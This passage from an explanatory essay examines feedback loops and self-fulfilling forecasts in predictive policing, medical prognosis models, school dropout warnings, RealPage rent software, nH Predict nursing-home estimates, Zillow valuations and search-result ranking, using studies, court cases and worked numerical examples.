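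Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, estimated how many people used illegal drugs in each part of Oakland, California, without relying on police data. They combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's make-up. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly poor, non-white areas as elsewhere. When Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records, it picked out those same areas. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

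The algorithm was only repeating a pattern already in the records, which doesn't require feedback. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran a simulation in which the police found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and the extra crimes went into the data for the following days. The algorithm gave a higher and higher probability that most crime happened in the places it had already chosen.

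The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows that a loop could form but can't measure its strength. The comparison with the health survey is also weakened by its assumption that drug users commit drug crimes where they live, which Lum acknowledges in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group.

PredPol had a different objection. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company said it doesn't forecast drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, answers that he and Lum chose drug crimes because they could compare the arrests with a health survey. He also cites emails in which PredPol's lobbyist offered drug-crime forecasts to the San Francisco police. Even so, the company's objection is a good one, because a feedback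 loop that arises with drug arrests may not arise with burglaries, which the police mostly hear about from victims.

### Two districts and one officer

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies the loop in a town with two districts, A and B, and a single police officer. Its model is an urn that holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B.

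1. Each day the officer draws a ball at random and patrols the district of that colour, so a district with 60% of the recorded crime gets about 60% of the patrols.
2. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour.
3. She puts the first ball back and draws again the next day.

Suppose she finds a crime on 10% of her days in A and 11% of her days in B. If patrols are to match crime, B should get 52.4% of them. She starts with equal records for A and B, and if she split 1,000 days evenly, she would find 50 crimes in A and 55 in B. B would account for 52.4% of these new records, which is correct. But she now goes to B more often. With 52.4% of the patrols, B produces 54.8% of the new records, so she patrols B even more.

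At every stage, the ratio of new records in B to new records in A is 1.1 times the ratio of patrols. The new records are therefore more lopsided than the patrols that produced them, unless one district gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues prove that B gets every patrol in the long run.

If each district starts with ten records and the process follows its average course, B will take about 800 years to build up twice as many records as A. Over any period that matters to a police chief, luck in the first few months would have much more effect than the difference in crime. Software that discards old records drifts faster, because new ones make up more of the total. When Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts, with 1% of the records discarded each day, nearly all the patrols ended up in the busier district within 1,000 days, although its fair share was 57%.

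If crime is exactly equal in the two districts, patrols don't drift steadily towards either one, but nothing pulls them back to an even split. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour is equally likely to settle at any share from 0 to 100%. Suppose it settles with 80% of the patrols in A. A will then produce 80% of the recorded crime, and checking the forecast against the records will show no error.

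The officer can correct the records if she allows for how often she was in each place. If she spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and finds a crime on 10% of days in both, she records 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Ensign and colleagues throw away each record with a probability equal to its district's share of the patrols. This removes 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, leaving nine of each. She could also keep every record and divide each district's total by its share of the patrols, which gives 100 for each. In the simulations, the correction brought the urns to the fair split, and PredPol's forecasts hovered around it with a good deal of noise.

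The method works only if she visits both districts sometimes and searches equally hard in each. If officers search more people per patrol in A, the corrected records will still exaggerate A's crime.

The loop is much weaker when the data include crimes that residents report. In the town with rates of 10% and 11%, if the officer gives residents' reports the same weight as her own discoveries, B ends up with 53.6% of the patrols, barely more than its fair share, instead of 100%. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports don't remove the distortion altogether, and that PredPol still went wrong in their simulations with many reports in the data. They also assume that residents report crime equally readily everywhere, which isn't so. Police behaviour can affect even the records that come from the public. Isaac cites research that found a net loss of 22,200 emergency calls from minority neighbourhoods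 in Milwaukee after police officers beat Frank Jude.

### What happened in real cities

The Los Angeles police tested PredPol's method in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time to spare. A random draw decided whether the map showed boxes chosen by the algorithm or by a crime analyst, and the officers didn't know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

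Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on the two kinds of day. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly. Police made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on the algorithm's days, but more crime also happened there. On those days, arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5% against 14.9%. Brantingham and Mohler disclose that they co-founded PredPol and are directors of it. This is a reason to want a replication, although the random draw left them little room to bias the result.

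The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' choices did, but it is poor evidence about feedback, because the two kinds of map alternated from day to day in the same streets. Any distortion that built up slowly in the records would have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues also caution that arrests made using the analysts' maps may already have been biased, and that "pessimism may be warranted" if a force uses data on arrests or discretionary crimes instead of reported crimes.

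Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) comes closer to measuring the feedback loop itself. She studied a large American jurisdiction, which she agreed not to name, where PredPol added two kinds of burglary to its forecasts in November 2019. The change moved some of the boxes shown to police, but the software kept calculating the old ones without displaying them. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers had patrolled with similar boxes that they would have patrolled without the change.

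Police presence reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 boxes. Recorded traffic incidents seem to have gone up, though that evidence is weaker. So the direction of the feedback loop depends on the kind of crime. When patrols deter burglars, fewer burglaries are recorded, and the software will in time send the police elsewhere. But stopping more drivers adds traffic offences to the records, which would keep bringing the police back if the forecasts used them. Jabri also found that the patrols widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for traffic incidents and serious violent crime, so the harm that critics feared can occur even where the forecasts deter crime.

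Elsewhere the forecasts may have made little difference to arrests. The Markup, a news organisation, examined arrest records from 11 places that used PredPol and found that an area's arrest rate was the same whether or not the software had flagged it at the time. If officers often ignored the forecasts, feedback through arrests can't have been strong.

In the newest work, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore with predictive software and with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers wherever recorded crime is high. Both produced feedback loops, so a police force that replaced its software with hot spots policing would still have the problem. The software was fairer and more accurate at first, but its bias grew faster, and in some versions the extra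 patrols went to white neighbourhoods.

### A model that looks better because patients do worse

In medicine, the most common test of a model can miss an error. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping.

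Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 patients with slow-growing tumours and 1,000 with fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70% survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive that long with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The model, trained on the old records, predicts 70% survival for the slow-growing group and 40% for the fast-growing group. The hospital treats only patients with a prediction above 50%.

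| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Deaths among 2,000 patients | 900 | 1,100 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Average squared error | 0.225 | 0.205 |

AUC, the "area under the curve", is the usual measure of how well a model separates patients who will survive from those who won't. It is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Here the model causes 200 extra deaths, but its AUC goes up because the patients it expected to do badly now do even worse, and its average error also goes down.

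van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this will happen in a simple setting with two groups of patients. They assume that doctors used to treat everyone or no one, that they now treat only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Some patients in each group must survive and some must die. Let *Y*<sub>1</sub> be a patient's outcome with treatment and *Y*<sub>0</sub> the outcome without it, where 1 means survival, and let *x* be the patient's group.

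- The model is self-fulfilling, meaning that its AUC stays the same or rises, if P(*Y*<sub>1</sub> = 1 | *x*) ≥ P(*Y*<sub>0</sub> = 1 | *x*) for both groups. In words, the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of survival.
- The model is harmful if it takes treatment away from a group for which P(*Y*<sub>1</sub> = 1 | *x*) > P(*Y*<sub>0</sub> = 1 | *x*), or gives treatment to a group for which the inequality runs the other way.

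A treatment that helps some patients and hurts none easily meets the first condition. If everyone used to get the treatment, and patients it was helping lose it because of the model, the second condition holds too. Neither condition involves the model's accuracy on the old records, so testing on those records cannot rule the problem out.

A model's AUC can also fall because a treatment works. Suppose some of a clinic's patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack and the rest have a 10% risk. The clinic starts giving only the higher-risk patients a drug, which cuts their risk to 12%. The AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.53, little better than a coin toss, because the two groups now have almost the same risk. A manager who looked only at the AUC might scrap the model.

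These results all come from proofs and calculations. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also computed many combinations of risks and treatment effects, and found that the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1 even without extreme assumptions, but they had no patient data. In practice, doctors do use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, for example, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. The scores can't show whether any of those patients would have benefited from more treatment. An insurer would face the same problem if it used forecasts of recovery time, such as those from the algorithm nH Predict, to decide when to stop paying for care.

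### Calibration before and after

Checking calibration, another common test, would reveal the hospital's mistake, at least for a while. A model is calibrated if its percentages are right, so that 40% of the patients with a forecast of 40% survive. The radiotherapy model was calibrated on the old records, but afterwards only 20% of the patients with that forecast survived.

The natural response is to retrain the model. The new model predicts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. The hospital still withholds radiotherapy from them and 20% survive, so the prediction is now correct. The model is performatively stable, as defined earlier, and later calibration checks will show no error.

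van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is calibrated both before and after deployment, without retraining, can't have changed anyone's chance of the outcome. The argument is short. The model gives each group the same forecast before and after. If the forecast equalled the group's survival rate before deployment and equals it again afterwards, the survival rate hasn't moved. So for each group, either the doctors treat it as they always did, or the treatment makes no difference to survival.

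Their conclusion that such a model is useless for deciding on treatment goes slightly too far, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the hospital had stopped giving radiotherapy to the patients with slow-growing tumours, their survival would have stayed at 70%, the model would have remained calibrated, and 1,000 people would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them.

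Errors of the opposite kind are easier to spot, though patients may be harmed first. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. It rated people with asthma as low-risk, probably because hospitals had been giving them intensive care. If doctors had sent them home, more of them would have died than the model predicted, and the error would have shown up in the records. When doctors withhold care because of a forecast, the resulting deaths contradict a good forecast but seem to confirm a bad one.

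van Geloven and colleagues argue that doctors need a forecast for each treatment they might give, much like the conditional forecasts described earlier for the bank. Adding the treatment to an ordinary model isn't enough. They entered the details of a 75-year-old smoker into a New Zealand model of heart disease, and it put her five-year risk at 15% if she took blood-pressure drugs and 11% if she didn't. The drugs hadn't raised her risk. People who take them tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which the model left out. A better forecast requires either randomised trials or records detailed enough to account for why doctors treated some patients and not others.

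### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

A school that learns which pupils are likely to drop out wants to keep them enrolled, which would make the forecast wrong. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts, such as test scores, family income and the size of the school, to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It labelled about 11% of pupils high-risk and 6% moderate-risk.

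In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 of these pupils. Nearly 97% of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The system was good at ranking pupils by risk. But we can't tell from these figures whether it helped anyone, because we don't know how many of the high-risk pupils would have graduated without the warning.

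Perdomo and colleagues used the cut-off between the labels to find out. The software added a small margin of error to each pupil's estimated chance of graduating, and labelled the pupil high-risk if the total was below 78.5%. A pupil at 78.4% and one at 78.6% are practically the same, but only the first is labelled high-risk and given priority for help. If graduation rates jump at the cut-off, the label is the likely cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

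Among 1,888 pupils within one percentage point of the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6, so the data are compatible with no effect or a large one. The estimated effect of being labelled moderate rather than low risk was 2.2 points, and that interval also includes zero. An earlier randomised trial of a similar system in 73 schools found a small fall in chronic absence after a year and no effect on the other outcomes it measured.

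The system consistently predicted lower graduation rates than the ones that followed. White pupils with a predicted chance of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time. Schools may have helped the pupils it flagged, but a label that adds roughly five points can't plausibly account for a difference of 45. Most of the gap came from forecasts that were too low. They underestimated white pupils more than equally at-risk non-white pupils, so a school that helped the pupils with the lowest predictions first would have put the white pupils ahead.

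The weak effect may have more to do with the schools than with the software. About two-thirds of districts logged in regularly. The state recommended that they start with high-risk pupils, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it gave them no set guidance on how to act on the scores.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed individual forecasts at all. They built a second model using only facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of pupils this model rated most at risk, 68% graduated, compared with 61% for a model that also used facts about individual pupils. If help raised any pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, helping 1,000 pupils from either list would produce 50 more graduates. That assumes the two groups would benefit equally, which nobody has tested, and the simpler model overlooks struggling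 pupils in good schools. Still, five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts, and schools like these can be identified without machine learning. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is finding help that works, rather than identifying the pupils who need it.

### Why some errors grow and others fade

Whether an error lasts depends largely on how much of the new data would have arrived regardless of the forecast. In the town with equal crime in both districts, suppose the police wrongly send 80 of every 100 patrols to A. They find eight crimes in A and two in B. If they learn only from these, they will send 80% of the next patrols to A, and the error will persist indefinitely. Now suppose that residents also report ten crimes in each district. A then has 18 records and B has 12, so A's share of patrols falls to 60%. If the police use only the latest records each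 time, A's next share is 53%, and the error keeps shrinking by two-thirds each round.

The error grows instead if each round passes on more error than it received. This happens in the town with rates of 10% and 11%, where the officer learns only from what she finds and her records are always more lopsided than her patrols. The same condition determines whether a bank's retraining stabilizes.

An error may continue to do harm after it disappears from the records. The retrained radiotherapy model's predictions are exactly right for patients who don't get the treatment, but 20 points too low for how the same patients would do if they got it. More data from that hospital won't correct this unless a doctor treats some of them anyway.

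Forecasts that defeat themselves can distort later models. Wisconsin retrained its models every year on pupils whose results it already knew. If extra help had worked, more of the pupils who got it would have graduated, and the next model would have rated similar pupils as fairly likely to graduate. Schools might then have stopped helping such pupils, much as hospitals following the pneumonia model would have sent people with asthma home. To prevent this, the state's engineers would have needed to know which pupils had received help, but nobody recorded this systematically.

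## When a forecast sets the rent or ends the care

A landlord who follows an estimate of the market rent, or a health insurer that follows an estimate of how long a patient will need care, helps to make the estimate true and may earn more as a result. By contrast, a police force has little to gain from patrolling the wrong district, and Wisconsin's schools did not profit when pupils dropped out.

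### How rent software uses landlords' data

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest American provider of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. Its customers are landlords. The people whose behaviour it predicts are tenants, who have no say in which software their landlord uses. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how two of its programs, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, turn landlords' private records into rents:

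1. RealPage collects rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, often directly from the software that landlords use to run their buildings.
2. In AI Revenue Management, one model predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat in a given building. Two others predict how likely current tenants are to renew, one of them using the rent they have been offered.
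3. The program estimates supply and demand for the building and recommends a rent, partly on the basis of competitors' private data.
4. The landlord accepts, changes or rejects the rent, or lets the software accept it automatically.
5. A tenant signs a lease, which joins the records that RealPage uses to recommend rents to this landlord and to its competitors.

A tenant's willingness to pay $2,000 for a flat depends on what else is available, so a signed lease may not be independent evidence of what the flat is worth. If nearby landlords follow the same software's recommendations, they may also ask for about $2,000. The lease then seems to confirm a market rent of $2,000, even if landlords who set their rents separately would have charged $1,900.

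According to the Justice Department, the software also treated increases and cuts differently. It would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' rents, but it could recommend one above a ceiling based on them. Suppose that every landlord in a town follows the software and charges $2,000, and that the floor and ceiling are 5% below and above the going rent. In a slow season, demand justifies a 10% cut, but the floor limits it to 5%, so rents fall to $1,900. In a busy season, demand justifies a 10% increase and the software allows all of it, so rents rise to $2,090. After another slow season and another busy one, they reach $2,184. If the ceiling had been as strict as the floor, they would have ended at about $1,990. In a real town, empty flats would eventually stop the rise, but until then each increase would raise the floor for the next slow season.

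### The case against RealPage

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large property managers as defendants the following January. They alleged that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information and align their prices, although each had signed up with RealPage separately. They also accused RealPage of using its data to monopolise the market for rent software. As evidence that the alignment was deliberate, the plaintiffs cited a saying RealPage and its customers used, that a rising tide lifts all ships.

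A 2022 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica prompted dozens of tenants to sue. ProPublica reports that RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said the company believes the way it uses data has reduced rents, left fewer flats empty and helped competition. It also reports prosecutors' claim that one landlord raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. Neither claim measures the software's effect, because neither compares rents with what the same landlords would have charged without it.

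Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, attempted this comparison with records of which property managers adopted pricing software between 2005 and 2019. Rents in buildings with the software rose more in booms than rents in other buildings in the same market, but fell more in slumps. Weissman could therefore be right about some buildings in some years. The economists then tested two explanations for the rents: that each landlord was maximising its own profit, or that users of the same software were taking account of one another's profits. The second explanation fitted better, and implied that coordination added about $25 to the average monthly rent in the buildings affected.

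In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing algorithms cost tenants in buildings that used them an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The council was part of a government that was suing RealPage at the time, so its estimate calls for some caution. Both figures also depend on a model of how landlords would have competed without the algorithms, since nobody can observe that directly. I think the evidence that the software raised rents is fairly good, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

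The theory of performative power would predict an increase of this kind. Competition protects people from an operator only if rivals set their rules independently, and tenants lose that protection if the rivals all take their prices from one supplier. If prosecutors were right, RealPage served its landlord customers well at their tenants' expense, and it did not have to mislead those customers to raise rents.

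### What the settlement changed

RealPage and the Justice Department agreed a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026, as WSOC-TV reported. RealPage paid no damages or fine and admitted no wrongdoing. The main rules are these:

- **Live use.** When the software calculates a rent, it can generally use only the landlord's own private data and public information. A building with too little history may borrow another owner's data, but only from a different metropolitan area.
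- **Training.** RealPage can train its models on private lease data only if the data are at least 12 months old and the lease has ended. It can't use rents at all, except to train the model that predicts how tenants will respond to a renewal offer.
- **Location.** RealPage's current models can't distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on private data can't distinguish areas within the country.
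- **Price limits.** If the software can exceed its ceiling by a certain percentage, it must be able to go below its floor by the same percentage. Each landlord chooses the percentage.
- **Acceptance.** RealPage can't require landlords to accept its recommendations or reward them for doing so.
- **Monitoring.** A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months. Officials can also inspect the software's code. The judgment lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four.

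The rule on live use breaks the most direct feedback loop, in which one landlord's new lease could quickly affect a competitor's rent. A slower loop remains, because the software can still use advertised rents, which are public. If a landlord advertises a flat at the recommended rent, that advertisement can influence the rent next door. But landlords have always been able to read each other's advertisements, and a ban on using them would be hard to justify.

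Perlman (2026), in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, reports that the government had to defend its settlement with RealPage in court against criticism from a group that favours stricter enforcement. RealPage said the settlement formalised changes it had already made or planned.

Tenants had also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements. They cover people who paid rent in buildings licensed to use the software at any time between October 2018 and November 2025. The total of nearly $360 million is less than a tenth of what the Council of Economic Advisers thought tenants had lost in 2023. We can't infer much from this, because both sides were avoiding the risk of a trial. The companies that settled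 deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

### From an estimated stay to a target

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65, normally covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a hospital stay of at least three days. About half of the people eligible for full benefits have Medicare Advantage, a version run by private insurers. The government pays these insurers a fixed monthly amount for each member, so they keep more if a patient goes home sooner.

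Many of them use nH Predict, a program made by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, explain how it works. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to eat with a spoon. The program finds similar patients in a database of six million and estimates how many days the new patient will stay in the nursing home.

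The algorithm estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although she still couldn't dress herself or use the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three additional weeks of care.

Ross and Herman obtained internal documents showing that naviHealth required case managers to keep their patients' combined time in nursing homes within 3% of the program's estimate in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. One former case manager, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her partly for missing this target. Other former employees thought the program was useful and objected only to how managers used it.

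UnitedHealth said naviHealth does not use the tool, or encourage employees to use it, to deny care. It said doctors make every decision to refuse payment, using Medicare's criteria. It also said the target was one of several performance measures and did not apply to individual patients. Even if a doctor signs every refusal, case managers assemble the records and recommend whether to ask for more time, and the target gives them a reason not to ask.

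The target was also very strict, even if the estimates were right on average. Suppose a case manager has 400 patients a year with an average estimate of 17 days, and individual stays have a standard deviation of ten days around it. The average stay will typically differ from the estimate by about half a day by chance, but 1% of 17 days is only about four hours. A case manager who never tried to shorten a stay would miss the target more than a third of the time. To meet it reliably, she would have to make patients' stays fit the estimates.

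Past stays may have been too long for some patients. Ross and Herman report that nursing homes spent decades increasing profits by keeping patients as long as possible, and one former case manager pointed out that people generally want to be at home and are at less risk of infection there. Ziad Obermeyer, a doctor who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that other stays were too short because patients couldn't afford to continue. In both cases, the length of the stay doesn't show how much care the patient needed.

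### Why cutting off payment makes the estimate look right

Suppose five similar patients would recover after 12, 16, 20, 26 and 36 days. The average is 22 days, so the program estimates 22 for each. If they all stay until they recover, the estimate is wrong by an average of 7.2 days.

Now suppose the insurer stops paying on day 22 and the two patients who haven't recovered go home. They leave exactly when the program predicted, and the average error falls to 3.6 days. The program appears twice as accurate, although nobody has improved it.

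If engineers then add the shortened stays to the database and base the next estimate on them, the estimate falls to 18.4 days. The insurer cuts off the next five patients sooner, and the cycle repeats:

| Estimate (days) | When payment ends | Average stay (days) | Average error (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | On recovery | 22 | 7.2 |
| 22 | On the estimated day | 18.4 | 3.6 |
| 18.4 | On the estimated day | 16.6 | 1.8 |
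| 16.6 | On the estimated day | 15.6 | 1.1 |
| 12 (the limit) | On the estimated day | 12 | 0 |

Eventually everyone leaves on day 12, including the patient who needed 36 days, so the estimate is always correct. As with the self-fulfilling cancer model, checking the program's accuracy would not reveal the harm.

The first step of this example probably happens in practice. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reports that patients and their advocates in several states noticed that payment often ended on the predicted date. The effect is weaker than in the example because some patients stay on at their own expense. Judith Sullivan, who couldn't climb the stairs to her front door, stayed another 18 days and was billed $10,406.36.

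It is unknown whether the later steps happen. NaviHealth said it had built its database over many years from reports on the care patients received, but it did not explain whether the database includes stays that insurers cut short. It also could not point Ross and Herman to any peer-reviewed study comparing its predicted discharge dates with what happened to patients.

### What successful appeals can tell us

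In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

Social media posts about the lawsuit often claim that the program has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces this number to the families' allegation that about 90% of appealed refusals were overturned. The families also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

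So if the insurer refused to continue paying for 10,000 patients, 20 would appeal and 18 would win. We would not know whether the other 9,980 refusals were correct. The share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong.

We also can't assume that the 20 patients who appealed were typical. People are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, or a relative who can spend days on the phone, but some patients with equally strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know they can. Moreover, an appeal reviews the insurer's refusal rather than the accuracy of the program's estimate. The program might correctly predict that a patient will leave after 17 days even though Medicare's rules entitle her to stay for 30. To measure the program's error rate, we would also have to include patients who never faced a refusal.

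Figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023 narrow the range only a little. Potter reports that they refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment, that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. So about a tenth of all refusals were overturned, and nobody reviewed the 88% that were not appealed.

A better method is to review a random sample of refusals, whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general of the US health department did this for refusals that 15 large insurers issued during one week in June 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth. The review found that 13% of the refused requests for advance approval met Medicare's rules. That is a serious failure rate, but far below 80% or 90%. It covers many kinds of care, so it isn't an estimate for nH Predict.

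### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed the patients' claims for breach of contract to proceed. The patients argue that UnitedHealth promised one process for deciding what to cover and secretly used another. They don't have to prove that the program was inaccurate, because using a different process could itself be a breach.

A ruling in March 2026 should produce better evidence about how the company used the program. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* lists what UnitedHealth must provide, including its analyses of nH Predict, performance and pay records for the staff involved, and documents going back to January 2017, before it introduced the program. The judge cited a Senate investigation which found that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled once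 it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That finding fits the patients' account, but other changes at the company could have contributed. The judge did not order UnitedHealth to hand over the program's source code, but I don't think this matters much, because the staff targets are more relevant.

By August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether the patients should be compensated for having paid too much for their insurance. The patients say they would have paid less had they known about nH Predict. UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the "filed-rate doctrine", which prevents courts from awarding damages that would in effect replace a price a regulator has approved. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, the patients' lawyers, Morbey and colleagues (2026), replied that the company had raised this far too late and that the patients were challenging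 a broken promise rather than an approved price. The court's timetable set 31 December 2026 for the patients' request to sue on behalf of everyone affected. At the time of these filings, no court had decided whether nH Predict determined who lost their care.

Since January 2024, stricter federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and barred them from ending payment based only on a predicted length of stay. UnitedHealth maintained that its practices already complied. In July 2026, two senators demanded records from UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana after new reports by the inspector general on refusals of care.

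### House values that nobody has to follow

The property website Zillow publishes estimates of what most American homes are worth, which it calls Zestimates. Sellers can consult them when choosing an asking price, and buyers when making an offer, but neither has to follow them. Zillow then uses the sale price to update its estimates for that home and for similar ones nearby.

Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, studied whether this loop makes errors persist. When Zillow changes its formula, some estimates jump even though nothing about the houses has changed, so the researchers could separate the effect of the estimate from that of the house. They found that asking prices and sale prices responded to the estimates, and that the estimates quickly responded to the new prices. But each response was smaller than the change that caused it,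 and in their simulations the errors disappeared.

Suppose Zillow overvalues a house by $10,000, half of the error ends up in the sale price, and half of that enters its next estimate for a similar house. The second house's estimate is $2,500 too high, the third's is off by $625, and the error soon becomes negligible. The nursing-home example has no such correction, because a patient who leaves on the estimated day provides no evidence that the estimate was too low.

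Zillow's estimates affect prices less than they might because a buyer who thinks a house is overvalued can offer less, and the lower price then enters the data. Zillow began buying homes in 2018, planning to resell them at a profit, and discovered how little control it had over prices. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business. It had paid more for many of the homes than it then expected to sell them for.

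## Are customers steered for profit? Search, shopping and chatbots

A person using a search engine usually can't tell whether the company has moved a better result further down the page, whereas a house buyer can dispute a Zillow estimate. Researchers have run experiments to measure how much such a move matters. Most of the evidence that companies rank things for their own gain comes from regulators and courts.

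### What a place on the page is worth

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An Engine Not a Camera*, a paper named after MacKenzie's book, measured how the layout of a results page affects clicks, without any access to Google's software. They wrote a browser extension, a small program that can change how web pages look, and 85 volunteers installed it. It works like this:

1. When a volunteer searches on Google, the extension hides the page before it appears.
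2. It picks one of seven layouts at random. One leaves the page as it was. The others swap two of the top three results, hide the advertisements or the Shopping box (a panel of products with pictures), or combine these changes.
3. It reveals the page about 40 milliseconds later, a delay too short to notice.
4. It records the position of the link that the volunteer clicks, but not the search terms or the website.

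Between September 2023 and January 2024 the extension logged 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded each volunteer's first four days, in case people behaved differently while thinking about the study, and any page whose parts the extension couldn't identify reliably. That left 45,625 clicks. Because people were shown layouts at random, a difference in clicks between two layouts is good evidence of the layout's effect.

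| Change to the page | Searches | Clicks the result lost |
|---|---|---|
| First result moved to second place | All Google | 44% |
| First result moved to third place | All Google | 63% |
| Second result moved to third place | All Google | 39% |
| First result moved to second place | All Bing | 53% |
| Shopping box added | Google, with a Shopping box | 23% (first result) |
| Shopping box and advertisements added | Google, with a Shopping box | 44% (first result) |
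| Both added, and first result moved to second place | Google, with a Shopping box | 66% |

In the top row, the result's share of all clicks fell from 43% to 24%. The Bing figure rests on only about 500 clicks. The extension could only hide things, so "added" means that the researchers compared Google's normal page with one where the extension had hidden the box or the advertisements. The 66% loss is a fall of 25 percentage points, from about 38% of clicks to 13%. Two successive losses of 44% would have roughly the same effect, leaving 31% of the original clicks.

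In every layout, whichever result came first got the most clicks. A company that judged its ranking by clicks alone would therefore have found each of these orders nearly right, much as a bank at a stable point sees no evidence against its model. Quality also affected clicks, since Google's first choice drew more clicks in first place than its second or third choice did when the extension put it there.

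The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally or by email, so the volunteers weren't a cross-section of the public. But the European Commission, using different data, had found a similar effect in Britain for a move of two places.

The Commission also tried an experiment on Bing, but had to stop it after a week because users reacted to the poorer results. This gives some support to the view that customers will leave a search engine that serves them badly. But in a test round, users gave no sign of noticing the extension's smaller changes, even though a single swap could reduce a website's clicks by nearly half.

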